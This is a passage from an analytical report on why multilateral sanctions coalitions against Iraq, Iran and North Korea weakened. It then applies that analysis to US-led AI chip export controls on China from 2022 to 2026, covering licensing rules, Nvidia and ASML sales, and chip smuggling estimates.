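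More than 85% of the estimated deaths therefore come from the lack of money. Donors provided only 24% of the $111 million that the UN requested for 2018. The sanctions may have discouraged some of them, but Féron and colleagues also blame donor fatigue, competing crises and political decisions. The figure of 3,968 should therefore not be cited as the number of people the sanctions killed. It also leaves out any harm to North Korea's own hospitals and farms, and that harm could be larger.

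A peace campaign that opposes the sanctions commissioned the report. One of its authors co-founded Ignis Community, an American aid group whose difficulties it describes at length. Ignis had built a centre in Pyongyang for children with developmental disabilities but could not get equipment in. The report blames the metal ban for a delay it dates from 2016, although the Council did not adopt the ban until December 2017. The problem was real, however, and lasted for years. *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the Committee allowed Ignis to ship medical equipment for such children on 18 September 2026, the first exemption it had confirmed in four months.

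### The border closure

North Korea closed its border in January 2020, which makes the sanctions' later effects almost impossible to measure. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) reported that the closure had nearly stopped trade and that floods had badly damaged the 2020 harvest. About six months later, the UN Panel of Experts (2022) said that it had almost no information from inside the country and could not easily separate the effects of sanctions from other causes.

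The Committee had just made its approval procedure faster when the border shut. Approved shipments could not arrive while it was closed, so researchers lost a chance to learn whether quicker approvals led to more aid.

North Korea's trade with China returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2025, but aid workers did not return. Staff of the UN's shipping agency who visited in November 2025 were the first international UN staff to enter the country since July 2024, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Sanctions do not explain the government's choice by then to admit goods but keep out the people who could report on who needed them.

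### What resolution 2664 changed

In December 2022 the Security Council voted 14–0, with India abstaining, to adopt resolution 2664, which created a humanitarian exception across UN sanctions. Governments must now allow the payments, goods and services that UN agencies, certain aid groups and their suppliers need for humanitarian work, even if a person or organisation under a UN asset freeze might benefit. The exception also applies to new UN sanctions unless the Council decides otherwise, according to HLS PILAC (2023), a research programme at Harvard Law School.

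The Council at first limited the exception to its sanctions on the Islamic State group and al-Qaida to two years. It made the exception permanent in 2024, as Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) explains.

The main weakness is that resolution 2664 covers only asset freezes. An aid group no longer needs the 1718 Committee's approval to pay a fee to a North Korean organisation whose assets are frozen, but it still needs approval to send a metal bed frame, because a different rule bans metal. The United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Updates to Implementation Notice* (2023) confirms that exemptions from every other restriction on North Korea still require case-by-case approval.

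The resolution did even less for Iran, where American sanctions caused most of the payment problems. The UN had lifted most of its sanctions on Iran in 2016, although an asset freeze on listed people and organisations lasted until October 2023. Resolution 2664 should also apply to the asset freeze that most Council members consider restored in 2025, but it cannot make European banks accept Iranian transfers.

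### A cause of erosion or an excuse for it

Humanitarian concern does not seem to have driven China and Russia's policy on North Korea, although both have argued that the Council should ease the sanctions because of the harm they cause civilians. China enforced the new export bans most strictly in 2018, the year for which Féron and colleagues estimate thousands of preventable deaths. European governments were likewise tightening their own sanctions on Iran during its medicine shortages of 2012 and 2013.

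In their drafts, China and Russia mainly requested relief for exports such as textiles and for workers abroad, both of which earn foreign currency for the state. This also casts some doubt on their humanitarian argument, but does not prove it insincere. Most of North Korea's textile workers are women, and a family that loses its wages may suffer more than one that waits for an aid parcel. Still, China and Russia proposed easing the sanctions in December 2019 even though the Committee had more than doubled its approvals that year.

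The expert panel had already agreed on what the consequences of sanctions were, but how to describe them became a political dispute. In 2022 two members objected to a heading that called the impact "unintended", and two wanted to call the consequences "adverse", according to NK News' *UN report betrays infighting over humanitarian impact of North Korea sanctions* (2022).

The evidence of genuine concern is better for governments that wanted to keep the sanctions. After more than a decade of debate about aid, fifty-three states, including the United States, Britain and France, sponsored resolution 2664.

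The two readings are compatible if humanitarian harm makes leaving a coalition easier to defend. In the participation condition, this harm lowers the penalty for breaking a commitment, because a government that stops enforcing sanctions can say that it is helping patients. Suppose staying is worth 11 to a government, including the penalty it avoids by keeping its commitment, and the trade it forgoes is worth 10. The government stays. If sympathy for the target's people reduces the penalty by 2, staying is worth only 9 and the government leaves. The humanitarian argument therefore changes the decision only when staying is worth slightly more than the forgone trade.

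Supporters of sanctions reply that well-designed exemptions help a coalition last by removing this excuse. Iraq offers some evidence for this. Oil-for-Food postponed the demand to end the embargo, and the Council agreed unanimously on narrower sanctions in 2002. All five permanent members also voted for resolution 2664, less than seven months after China and Russia had vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. But fifteen months after voting for the resolution, Russia ended the expert panel. Exemptions can probably reassure a government that wants to stay in the coalition but finds the sanctions hard to defend, though they gave Russia no reason to stop buying North Korean shells.

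The lead state also has to let the exemptions work. The nine-month hold on the 17 projects made the United States look responsible for delaying aid to hungry people, and Russia took advantage of this. When the hold ended, Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that common sense had prevailed in Washington.

North Korea can weaken this criticism by refusing aid. In October 2026, after reports that the UN had approved a shipment, Kim Jong Un's sister called a South Korean plan to send medical equipment an "insult" and a "provocation", according to *Seoul’s plan to send medical aid to North Korea is a ‘provocation’* (Kim, 2026). A target can blame the coalition for a shortage when a permit takes months to obtain, but if it turns away an approved shipment, it has to explain why.

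## What the three campaigns have in common and where they differ

Kerr's Arms Control Association article *Looking Back* counts Iraq, Iran and North Korea as the only countries the Security Council has sanctioned over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the table, "widest agreement" is the vote that took UN restrictions to their greatest extent with all five permanent members in favour.

| Campaign | First UN sanctions | Widest agreement | First open break by a permanent member | Loss of independent monitoring | Legal end or present status |
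|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | August 1990 | August 1990 | October 1997: China, France and Russia abstain | December 1998: inspectors leave for almost four years | Trade embargo lifted in May 2003 |
| Iran | December 2006 | June 2010 | May 2018: the United States leaves the nuclear agreement | June 2025: inspectors shut out; September 2026: panel vetoed | Lifted in January 2016; restored in September 2025, which Russia and China deny |
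| North Korea | October 2006 | December 2017 | May 2022: China and Russia veto new sanctions | April 2024: panel ends | In force |

Iraq faced a nearly complete embargo from the start, so the Council could do little afterwards except loosen it. The sanctions on Iran and North Korea grew over years. China co-drafted a round of the North Korea sanctions with the United States, according to Open Nuclear Network's *UN Security Council Sanctions on the DPRK*.

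Monitoring of both Iraq and North Korea ended within two years of the open break, while the sanctions stayed in force. In Iran's case, the UN Security Council had already lifted the sanctions when the break came.

The monitoring column mixes two jobs, because Iraq's inspectors looked for weapons while North Korea's panel traced trade. Iran lost both.

### Why the dates give no average

The time from widest agreement to first open break was seven years and two months for Iraq, seven years and eleven months for Iran, and four years and five months for North Korea. The mean is six and a half years, but it is almost useless for predicting when another coalition would break.

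One reason is that an abstention, a withdrawal and a double veto are very different acts, and other dates are just as defensible. Suppose the break over Iraq was the flights to Baghdad in September 2000, the one over Iran was Russia and China's rejection of the restored sanctions in 2025, and the one over North Korea was their 2019 draft to ease the sanctions. The gaps are then about ten, fifteen and two years, with a mean of nine.

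Even with the original dates, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about two to eleven years. That calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but the same five permanent members decided all three, and Russia's quarrel with the West affected both of the later ones.

### What came before each break

If something caused a break, it should have come first, and it should have been absent or weaker when governments kept to the sanctions.

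Commercial gain as an explanation passes the timing test for Iraq, since France and Russia were discussing oil fields there before they abstained, but it fits Iran and North Korea poorly. China was already a large buyer of Iranian oil when it voted for the widest UN sanctions in 2010. The United States stood to gain few sales to Iran by leaving the agreement, and it gave up the sales it had. China enforced the North Korean export bans most strictly in 2018, when they cost its traders most. Even in the Iraq campaign, France, Russia and China voted with the United States in May 2002, when their companies had billions of dollars in Iraqi contracts.

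Commercial gain seems to do more to weaken enforcement at borders and ports than to cause open breaks in the Security Council. Jordan, Dubai's merchants and Shandong's refiners all did business that the sanctions had made unusually profitable.

Humanitarian harm in Iraq also came about six years before the coalition broke, but shortages of medicine and aid did not break the coalitions against Iran and North Korea. In the negotiations before the vetoes of May 2022, China and Russia argued that tougher sanctions would worsen conditions for North Koreans, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023), though they had accepted much harsher measures in 2017. In 2025 they argued mainly that the restored sanctions on Iran were legally invalid.

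The dates best fit the explanation that each coalition weakened because a member's aims or alliances changed. Seven months before the abstentions of 1997, Madeleine Albright said that disarmament would not end the Iraq sanctions. North Korean munitions began to reach Russia six months before Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel. In 2018 the American government wanted more from Iran than the nuclear agreement required.

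However, coalition members with different aims can still cooperate. For eleven years, the United States and China wanted different things from North Korea but voted together because the sanctions served both. By contrast, the Council condemned India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 but imposed no sanctions. Kerr notes that the United States and others dropped their own sanctions fairly soon and built closer ties. Those governments had hardly had time to tire of enforcing the sanctions.

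The United States also demanded more than the agreed terms required in both Iraq and Iran. A CIA study that Kerr cites found that Iraq decided in 1995 to stop hiding its weapons work, drew more suspicion by doing so, and concluded that inspections would never end the sanctions. A Federation of American Scientists (FAS) issue brief on Iran and North Korea argues that sanctions can change a target's policy only if the target is confident that complying will bring relief. The United States damaged Iraq's confidence in 1997 and Iran's in 2018.

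This explanation risks fitting any case, because anyone looking back after a break can usually find some aim that had changed. Albright's speech and the munitions shipments reduce that risk because they can be dated. There is no comparable evidence for China's 2022 veto. China had no new alliance with North Korea and no need for its shells, so the best explanation is its growing rivalry with the United States, which is much harder to date.

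### Whether "fatigue" is the right word

People who wrote about Iraq often used the word "fatigue" or something like it. Global Policy Forum describes "a palpable sense of sanctions fatigue" among Council members in the 1990s, which it traces to suffering in Iraq and Haiti. MERIP's *The Politics of Consensus in the Gulf* (2000) says that Iraq played on "sanctions exhaustion" to split the coalition. Distress at the harm sanctions do to others is different from unwillingness to keep bearing the burden oneself, and it can pass when the sanctions change. After the Council moved to asset freezes and travel bans on named people, the number of UN sanctions regimes rose again, passing fifteen in the mid-2010s.

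The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 fails the test, because the United States left in order to enforce more sanctions. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) argued that the United States, the coalition's most committed member, had damaged multilateral sanctions against weapons programmes and that the next administration had to repair the damage.

Russia's turn against sanctions is a better test, because Russia did reduce its enforcement. *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023* (Peez and Scherzinger, 2025) used a language model to classify 6,044 Council speeches as supporting UN sanctions, opposing them or neutral. Russia opposed them in 33% of its speeches on the subject in the 1990s, 20% in the 2000s, 47% in the 2010s and 66% from 2020 to 2023. China's figures over the same periods were 55%, 30%, 34% and 42%.

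Opposition from both countries fell for a decade before it rose, although fatigue should build up with time. Peez and Scherzinger date Russia's change to between 2011 and 2014, when the Council authorised force in Libya, Syria's civil war began and Western governments sanctioned Russia over Crimea. Elected members from outside the West, many of which also lose trade through sanctions, opposed them in only 10% of their speeches and showed no marked decline in support.

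These figures are rough. The model agreed with human coders on about three-quarters of a 100-speech sample, elected members change every year, and speeches don't show whether a country enforces sanctions. The figures also don't explain why Russia, which had already turned against sanctions in general, voted for snapback in 2015 and for the harshest North Korea resolutions in 2016 and 2017. General hostility evidently was not enough to make it break with the coalition. Russia ended the North Korea panel only after it stood to gain from doing so and had conduct of its own to hide.

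The same pattern appeared in Mali. Russia blocked the renewal of UN sanctions there in August 2023, after the monitoring panel had documented abuses involving the Russian military company Wagner. Western diplomats saw this as retaliation, according to Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*. Fatigue is an even less likely explanation in this case, because the sanctions began only in 2017 and cost Russia almost nothing.

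Fatigue may best describe the lead state, the United States, given its caution over inspections in Iraq by 1998 and the burden of the 2026 blockade. It does not describe Jordan, which was reluctant from the start.

### What each remedy changed

Each remedy affected a different part of the participation condition, the balance between a government's reasons to stay in a coalition and the trade it gives up by staying.

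| Remedy | Term it changed | What it left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Iraq's neighbours | Raised compensation, but American waivers let a neighbour keep its aid while trading | The gains open to larger states such as Russia and France |
| Exemptions for civilian goods, medicine and some oil purchases | Reduced the trade forgone and weakened the humanitarian excuse for leaving | Disputes over what the sanctions were for |
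| Secondary sanctions | Raised the expected penalty, mainly for companies | Firms with no American business and states already under heavy sanctions |
| Snapback | Restored a legal commitment, so that breaking it had a cost | The choices of governments that denied the commitment existed |
| Monitoring by willing states | Raised the chance of exposure, and so the expected penalty | Governments that did not mind exposure |

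None of the five directly raises the security benefit, and a fall in that benefit best explains the open breaks. Such a fall is hard to offset by other means. Suppose a government gains 6 in security from enforcing sanctions, would lose 2 by breaking its commitment, expects a penalty of 1 for leaving, and forgoes trade worth 8. It stays, because its reasons for staying total 9 and the trade is worth only 8. If it then allies itself with the target, the security benefit falls to zero and the total drops to 3. Doubling both the penalty and the loss from breaking its commitment raises the total to 6, which is still less than the value of the trade.

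The security benefit sometimes rose, but mostly because of events outside the coalition's control. North Korea's missile tests brought China into the sanctions of 2017, and Iranian attacks led the United Arab Emirates to stop trading with Iran in 2026. Kerr says that support for the Iraq sanctions was eroding until the attacks of 11 September 2001. If coalition members had only been growing tired of enforcement, these events would not have reversed the decline in support.

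A lead state can at least avoid reducing the benefit that other states see in sanctions by keeping to the purpose they accepted. The revised Iraq sanctions of 2002 are the best example, because they narrowed the aim and also reduced the amount of trade that states had to give up.

France has said it will study how to enforce the Iran sanctions. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions a team, modelled on the one for North Korea, that would include France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Such a team could expose a trading company in a neutral country that still fears a penalty, but it would have much less effect on Russia.

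### Whether UN backing protected the coalitions

Drezner argued that an international organisation can make a fragile coalition sturdy. In a footnote, he accepted that the general argument for organisations would be false if formal bodies failed as often as improvised coalitions. The Security Council backed all three of the coalitions examined here, and all three weakened.

These three cases of erosion do not show whether UN backing helps a coalition last, because there is no comparable failure rate for coalitions without it. Drezner measured the target's concessions rather than how long members stayed. Judged by concessions, the three campaigns had mixed results. Iraq lost its banned weapons, though only after a military defeat, Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, and North Korea made no lasting concessions.

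His explanations of how organisations help do look weaker now. He cited the payments to Jordan and Turkey as an example of an organisation keeping members loyal, but the UN mostly issued appeals for aid. He also expected regular meetings to reassure members, but the Council's divided votes on Iraq did the opposite.

His point about reputation has more support. France and Russia never vetoed an Iraq resolution, and they defended the flights to Baghdad as a correct reading of the rules. Russia still treats the North Korea sanctions as law while breaking them. Governments that act this way presumably expect open defiance to do them some harm.

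Drezner's defenders could reply that the coalitions would have collapsed sooner without UN backing. The grain embargo against the Soviet Union, which lacked that backing and lasted only fifteen months, is weak evidence for this because it covered one commodity and targeted a superpower.

Iran is a closer case. European governments refused to join the American embargo in 1995 and adopted nearly equivalent measures only after a UN resolution in 2010 gave them a basis for doing so. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute* (2014) notes that several EU countries had been helping Iran evade sanctions until then, and says the EU's participation made the sanctions hurt. The UN may therefore have helped to recruit members that a smaller organisation then kept compliant. However, the American oil sanctions after 2018 worked for a time without the support of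 either organisation.

The North Korean case also offers some support, since most governments other than China and Russia apparently still observe the ban on North Korean workers. American pressure may be part of the reason.

The reply is therefore plausible for ordinary members, but much less plausible for permanent members of the Security Council. Drezner assumed that a government that leaves a coalition damages an organisation it values. But a permanent member can also use the organisation against the coalition, by vetoing a panel or refusing consensus in a committee. It can protect other violators in the same way, as France and Russia did when they opposed singling out Syria over its pipeline, and as the United States had done for Jordan.

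## AI chip export controls as a present-day test, 2022–2026

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. A few governments have since joined it. They have no treaty or UN mandate, and China could veto any resolution that would give them a mandate. Each government licenses its own exporters and can change its rules without asking the others, so the reverse veto, snapback and panels of experts do not apply here.

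China is also a great power, unlike Iraq, Iran and North Korea. It buys a large share of what the restricted companies sell, and it can retaliate. It also has no obvious way to get the controls lifted. Iraq could in principle have escaped its embargo by disarming, but the United States isn't asking China to do anything comparable. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, describes the aim as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Because that aim amounts to keeping a rival behind, the controls have no natural end date.

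### Why a few countries are enough

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Japanese firms supply other essential tools and most of the light-sensitive coatings for the silicon. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

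When the United States cut its grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, Argentina could step in as a supplier almost at once. No other company could replace ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, that quickly. The coalition enforcing chip export controls therefore needs few members, but losing any one of them would badly weaken it.

The United States also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to ship an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to China, regardless of the Taiwanese government's position. The rule works much like secondary sanctions, except that the legal claim attaches to the goods.

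### Dutch and Japanese controls

The October 2022 rules restricted exports of AI chips based on how fast they calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. BIS extended the restrictions to those versions a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

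The United States acted first and recruited partners afterwards. In January 2023 it reached an informal understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in September. The Dutch government had never given ASML permission to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its new rules, probably to reduce the risk of retaliation.

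American officials wanted broader controls, and in October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover. In September 2024 the Dutch government added those models to its own licensing rules, which returned decisions about exporting them to the Netherlands.

Servicing was harder to agree on. A ban on selling new lithography machines has little effect for years if the old ones keep running, which requires regular maintenance and spare parts. In 2024 American officials urged the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, replied that he would take ASML's economic interests into account. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the national security case for further restrictions was becoming harder to make.

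In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*, 2024). It largely exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. This gave both governments a reason to keep those controls, since their companies might otherwise have needed American licenses.

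### What Nvidia and ASML stood to lose

The next table gives the two companies' sales to China from their annual reports. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the years match only roughly, and its figures include Hong Kong and products other than AI chips.

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of ASML's total | Nvidia's sales to China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
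| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Both companies sold about three times as much to China in 2024 as in 2022. Chinese chipmakers bought older lithography machines, partly to get ahead of further restrictions, and Nvidia sold chips that stayed under the limits. The two companies might have grown faster without the controls.

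When the Dutch argued with Washington about servicing, ASML was earning more than a third of its revenue in China. The Dutch were resisting the next restriction to protect business that the coalition still allowed. This fits poorly with any account in which a government gives in as its losses accumulate.

Nvidia depended on China less each year because its sales elsewhere grew faster, but it still lobbied hard. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in 2025 that China's market for AI chips could soon be worth $50 billion a year. He had a reason to estimate high, but even half that amount would have exceeded Nvidia's total sales in China in 2024.

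### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also covered the weights (the numbers set during training) of the largest closed AI models. Eighteen close allies would have been mostly exempt, while most other countries would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

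Under the rule, the United States asked many governments to accept limits over a dispute that was not theirs. In May 2025, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but did not issue one for eighteen months.

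Dropping the Diffusion Rule also loosened an older control, apparently by accident. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in another country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement elsewhere in the regulations. Once the government stopped enforcing the rule, companies could argue about whether that part still applied. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did. A BIS spokesperson said this had been the law since 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

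### H20 and H200 sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed itself. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed and China had begun to restrict. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

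By then China was discouraging its companies from buying the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which Nvidia denied. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump then said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20 (the date is from ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). In return, the government would take 25% of the revenue. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on license applications for such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

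The government collects its share through a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips are routed through the United States.

Deliveries of H200 chips to China were still negligible in July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. China admitted its first H200s in August under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each buyer's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

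Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

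If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong came from other sales, or the reported number of chips is too high.

In *A Model of the Chip War*, Park (2021) predicted that lifting such a ban would not bring the old trade back. In Park's model, a government forbids its dominant supplier from selling to a foreign customer that depends on that supplier. The customer then helps a less advanced supplier enter the market, although both have to invest before the substitute is usable. Park based the model on Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea, which led Korean firms to turn to new suppliers.

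A hypothetical example shows why the original seller is worse off even after a ban ends. An American chip gives a Chinese company computing worth $100,000. A Chinese chip gives it computing worth $70,000 and sells for $50,000, a gain of $20,000, but the company must first spend $15,000 per chip adapting its software. Before the ban, the Chinese chip therefore offers a net gain of only $5,000, and the American seller can charge up to $95,000. The ban forces the company to adapt its software. When the ban ends, the software is already adapted, so the Chinese chip offers the full $20,000 gain and the American seller can charge no more than $80,000.

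The H200 case fits Park's prediction but not the reason for it. In the model, the customer decides whether to return to its old supplier. China's internet companies wanted the chips, but their government held them back to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. The model also assumes the new supplier can produce as much as its customer needs, which the controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to prevent.

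For most of 2026, China's own import policy limited H200 sales more than American rules did, because China refused trade that the United States had approved. Iraq and Iran, by contrast, had wanted more trade than the coalitions against them would allow.

### Licences for five more countries

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting time on one in Malaysia or Thailand over the internet. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, filled data centres across South-east Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Renting alone is not diversion, because the permitted buyer keeps the chip. But Megaspeed has also come under scrutiny over whether chips went on to China illegally. It says it complies with all applicable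 laws. Singapore was still investigating the company in November 2026, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026).

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule against this trade, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

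A second requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

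Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An H200 chip scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, counted across linked data centres. Companies train leading AI models on many thousands of chips, so the requirement should not affect most small customers. The law firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about whether past rentals were legal could be challenged.

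Park expected that a lead state would have to make side payments to governments that give up profitable sales, but doubted that money alone would be enough. The Commerce Department offers no money in this rule. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, tighten their access to chips or penalise the people involved.

The exemption also puts most of the burden on local companies. An American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom.

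Singapore said it was studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). It also said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Singapore and Malaysia resemble the trading states in Early's study of sanctions-busting, since both have open economies, trade heavily with China and are on good terms with the United States.

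The rule also exposed a quarrel inside the American government. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not. Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

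The timing was partly due to a scandal. Huang had resigned days earlier, after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, said the news had damaged the case for selling chips to China because Huang had been one of its main advocates.

### How many chips reach forbidden buyers

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked from reported cases and other indirect evidence, and had to judge how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The top of their range is tens of times the bottom, so the middle figure deserves little weight on its own.

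Other estimates are based on documents. The *Financial Times* examined sales contracts and company filings, and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. In December 2025, American prosecutors said one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Both figures are minimums, because journalists and prosecutors can only count the deals they find. Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but the prosecutors' case makes that claim hard to maintain.

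Legal routes, which better customs checks would not have affected, may have mattered more than smuggling. AsiaOne reports that while the Diffusion Rule was neither enforced nor replaced, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. If the report from Hong Kong is right, the number of H200s waiting there in November 2026 was about four times the middle estimate for a whole year's smuggling.

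### How fast commercial pressure worked

At first sight, commercial pressure weakened the AI chip controls much faster than it weakened the embargo on Iraq. France, Russia and China took seven years to break openly with that embargo. The United States abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months and the H20 ban after three, and it approved exports of the H200 a little over three years after the first controls.

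| Change | Commercial reason | Strategic or political reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: the United States drops the Diffusion Rule | Chip and data-centre sales worldwide | Objections from partners and allies |
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Nvidia's lost sales | Need for Chinese rare-earth magnets |
| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | Nvidia's lobbying; 25% of revenue | Better relations after a summit with Xi Jinping |
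| 2025–2026: China limits purchases | None for the buyers, who wanted the chips | Less dependence on American technology |
| November 2026: new licence rules | None for Nvidia | Chinese use of data centres abroad; the Nvidia scandal |

Huang lobbied for months to allow H200 exports, and Trump adopted the policy Huang wanted. A commercial explanation is also consistent with Bapat and Kwon's model, in which governments are least inclined to enforce sanctions when their own firms dominate the target's market, as Nvidia once did in China.

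The government's share of the revenue is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips raises about $600 million, a trivial sum in the federal budget. But the arrangement does create a bad incentive. Unlike compensation paid to coalition members to keep enforcing, it gives the lead state money each time it makes an exception.

The H20 decision looks more like a response to retaliation. China could restrict the supply of magnets that American carmakers and arms manufacturers needed, a kind of leverage that Iraq and North Korea never had. In October 2025 it threatened much wider restrictions on rare earths. After Trump met Xi at the end of that month, China suspended them, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Fear of losing essential supplies explains that exchange better than Nvidia's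 profits do.

Huang's argument for selling chips was also strategic: he said that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Officials who agreed with him still wanted to contain China but disagreed with the Treasury about how to do it, so they would see sales to China as a success while the Treasury would see them as an erosion of the controls. Because Nvidia profits if Huang's view prevails, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the argument was about security.

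Commercial fatigue explains the allies' record even less well. ASML had more at stake in China, relative to its size, than Nvidia. Yet the Netherlands widened its controls in September 2024 and again in April 2025, when it added more measuring and inspection equipment. Fear of American licensing may have been one reason. The loosening began with the United States, which had no stronger partner to answer to.

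The new rule will test whether that has changed. The Commerce Department, which reportedly fought the rule, will decide on the licence applications, and the first deadline is in February 2027.

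## Would AI's commercial value speed or slow enforcement fatigue?

The sanctions on Iraq never required France or Russia to disarm. Similarly, governments that restrict chip sales to China give up some exports, but their own companies are still free to build the most capable AI they can. Countries that joined an international limit on AI would give up more, because they would have to restrict their own companies as well as everyone else's.

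### What members would have to enforce

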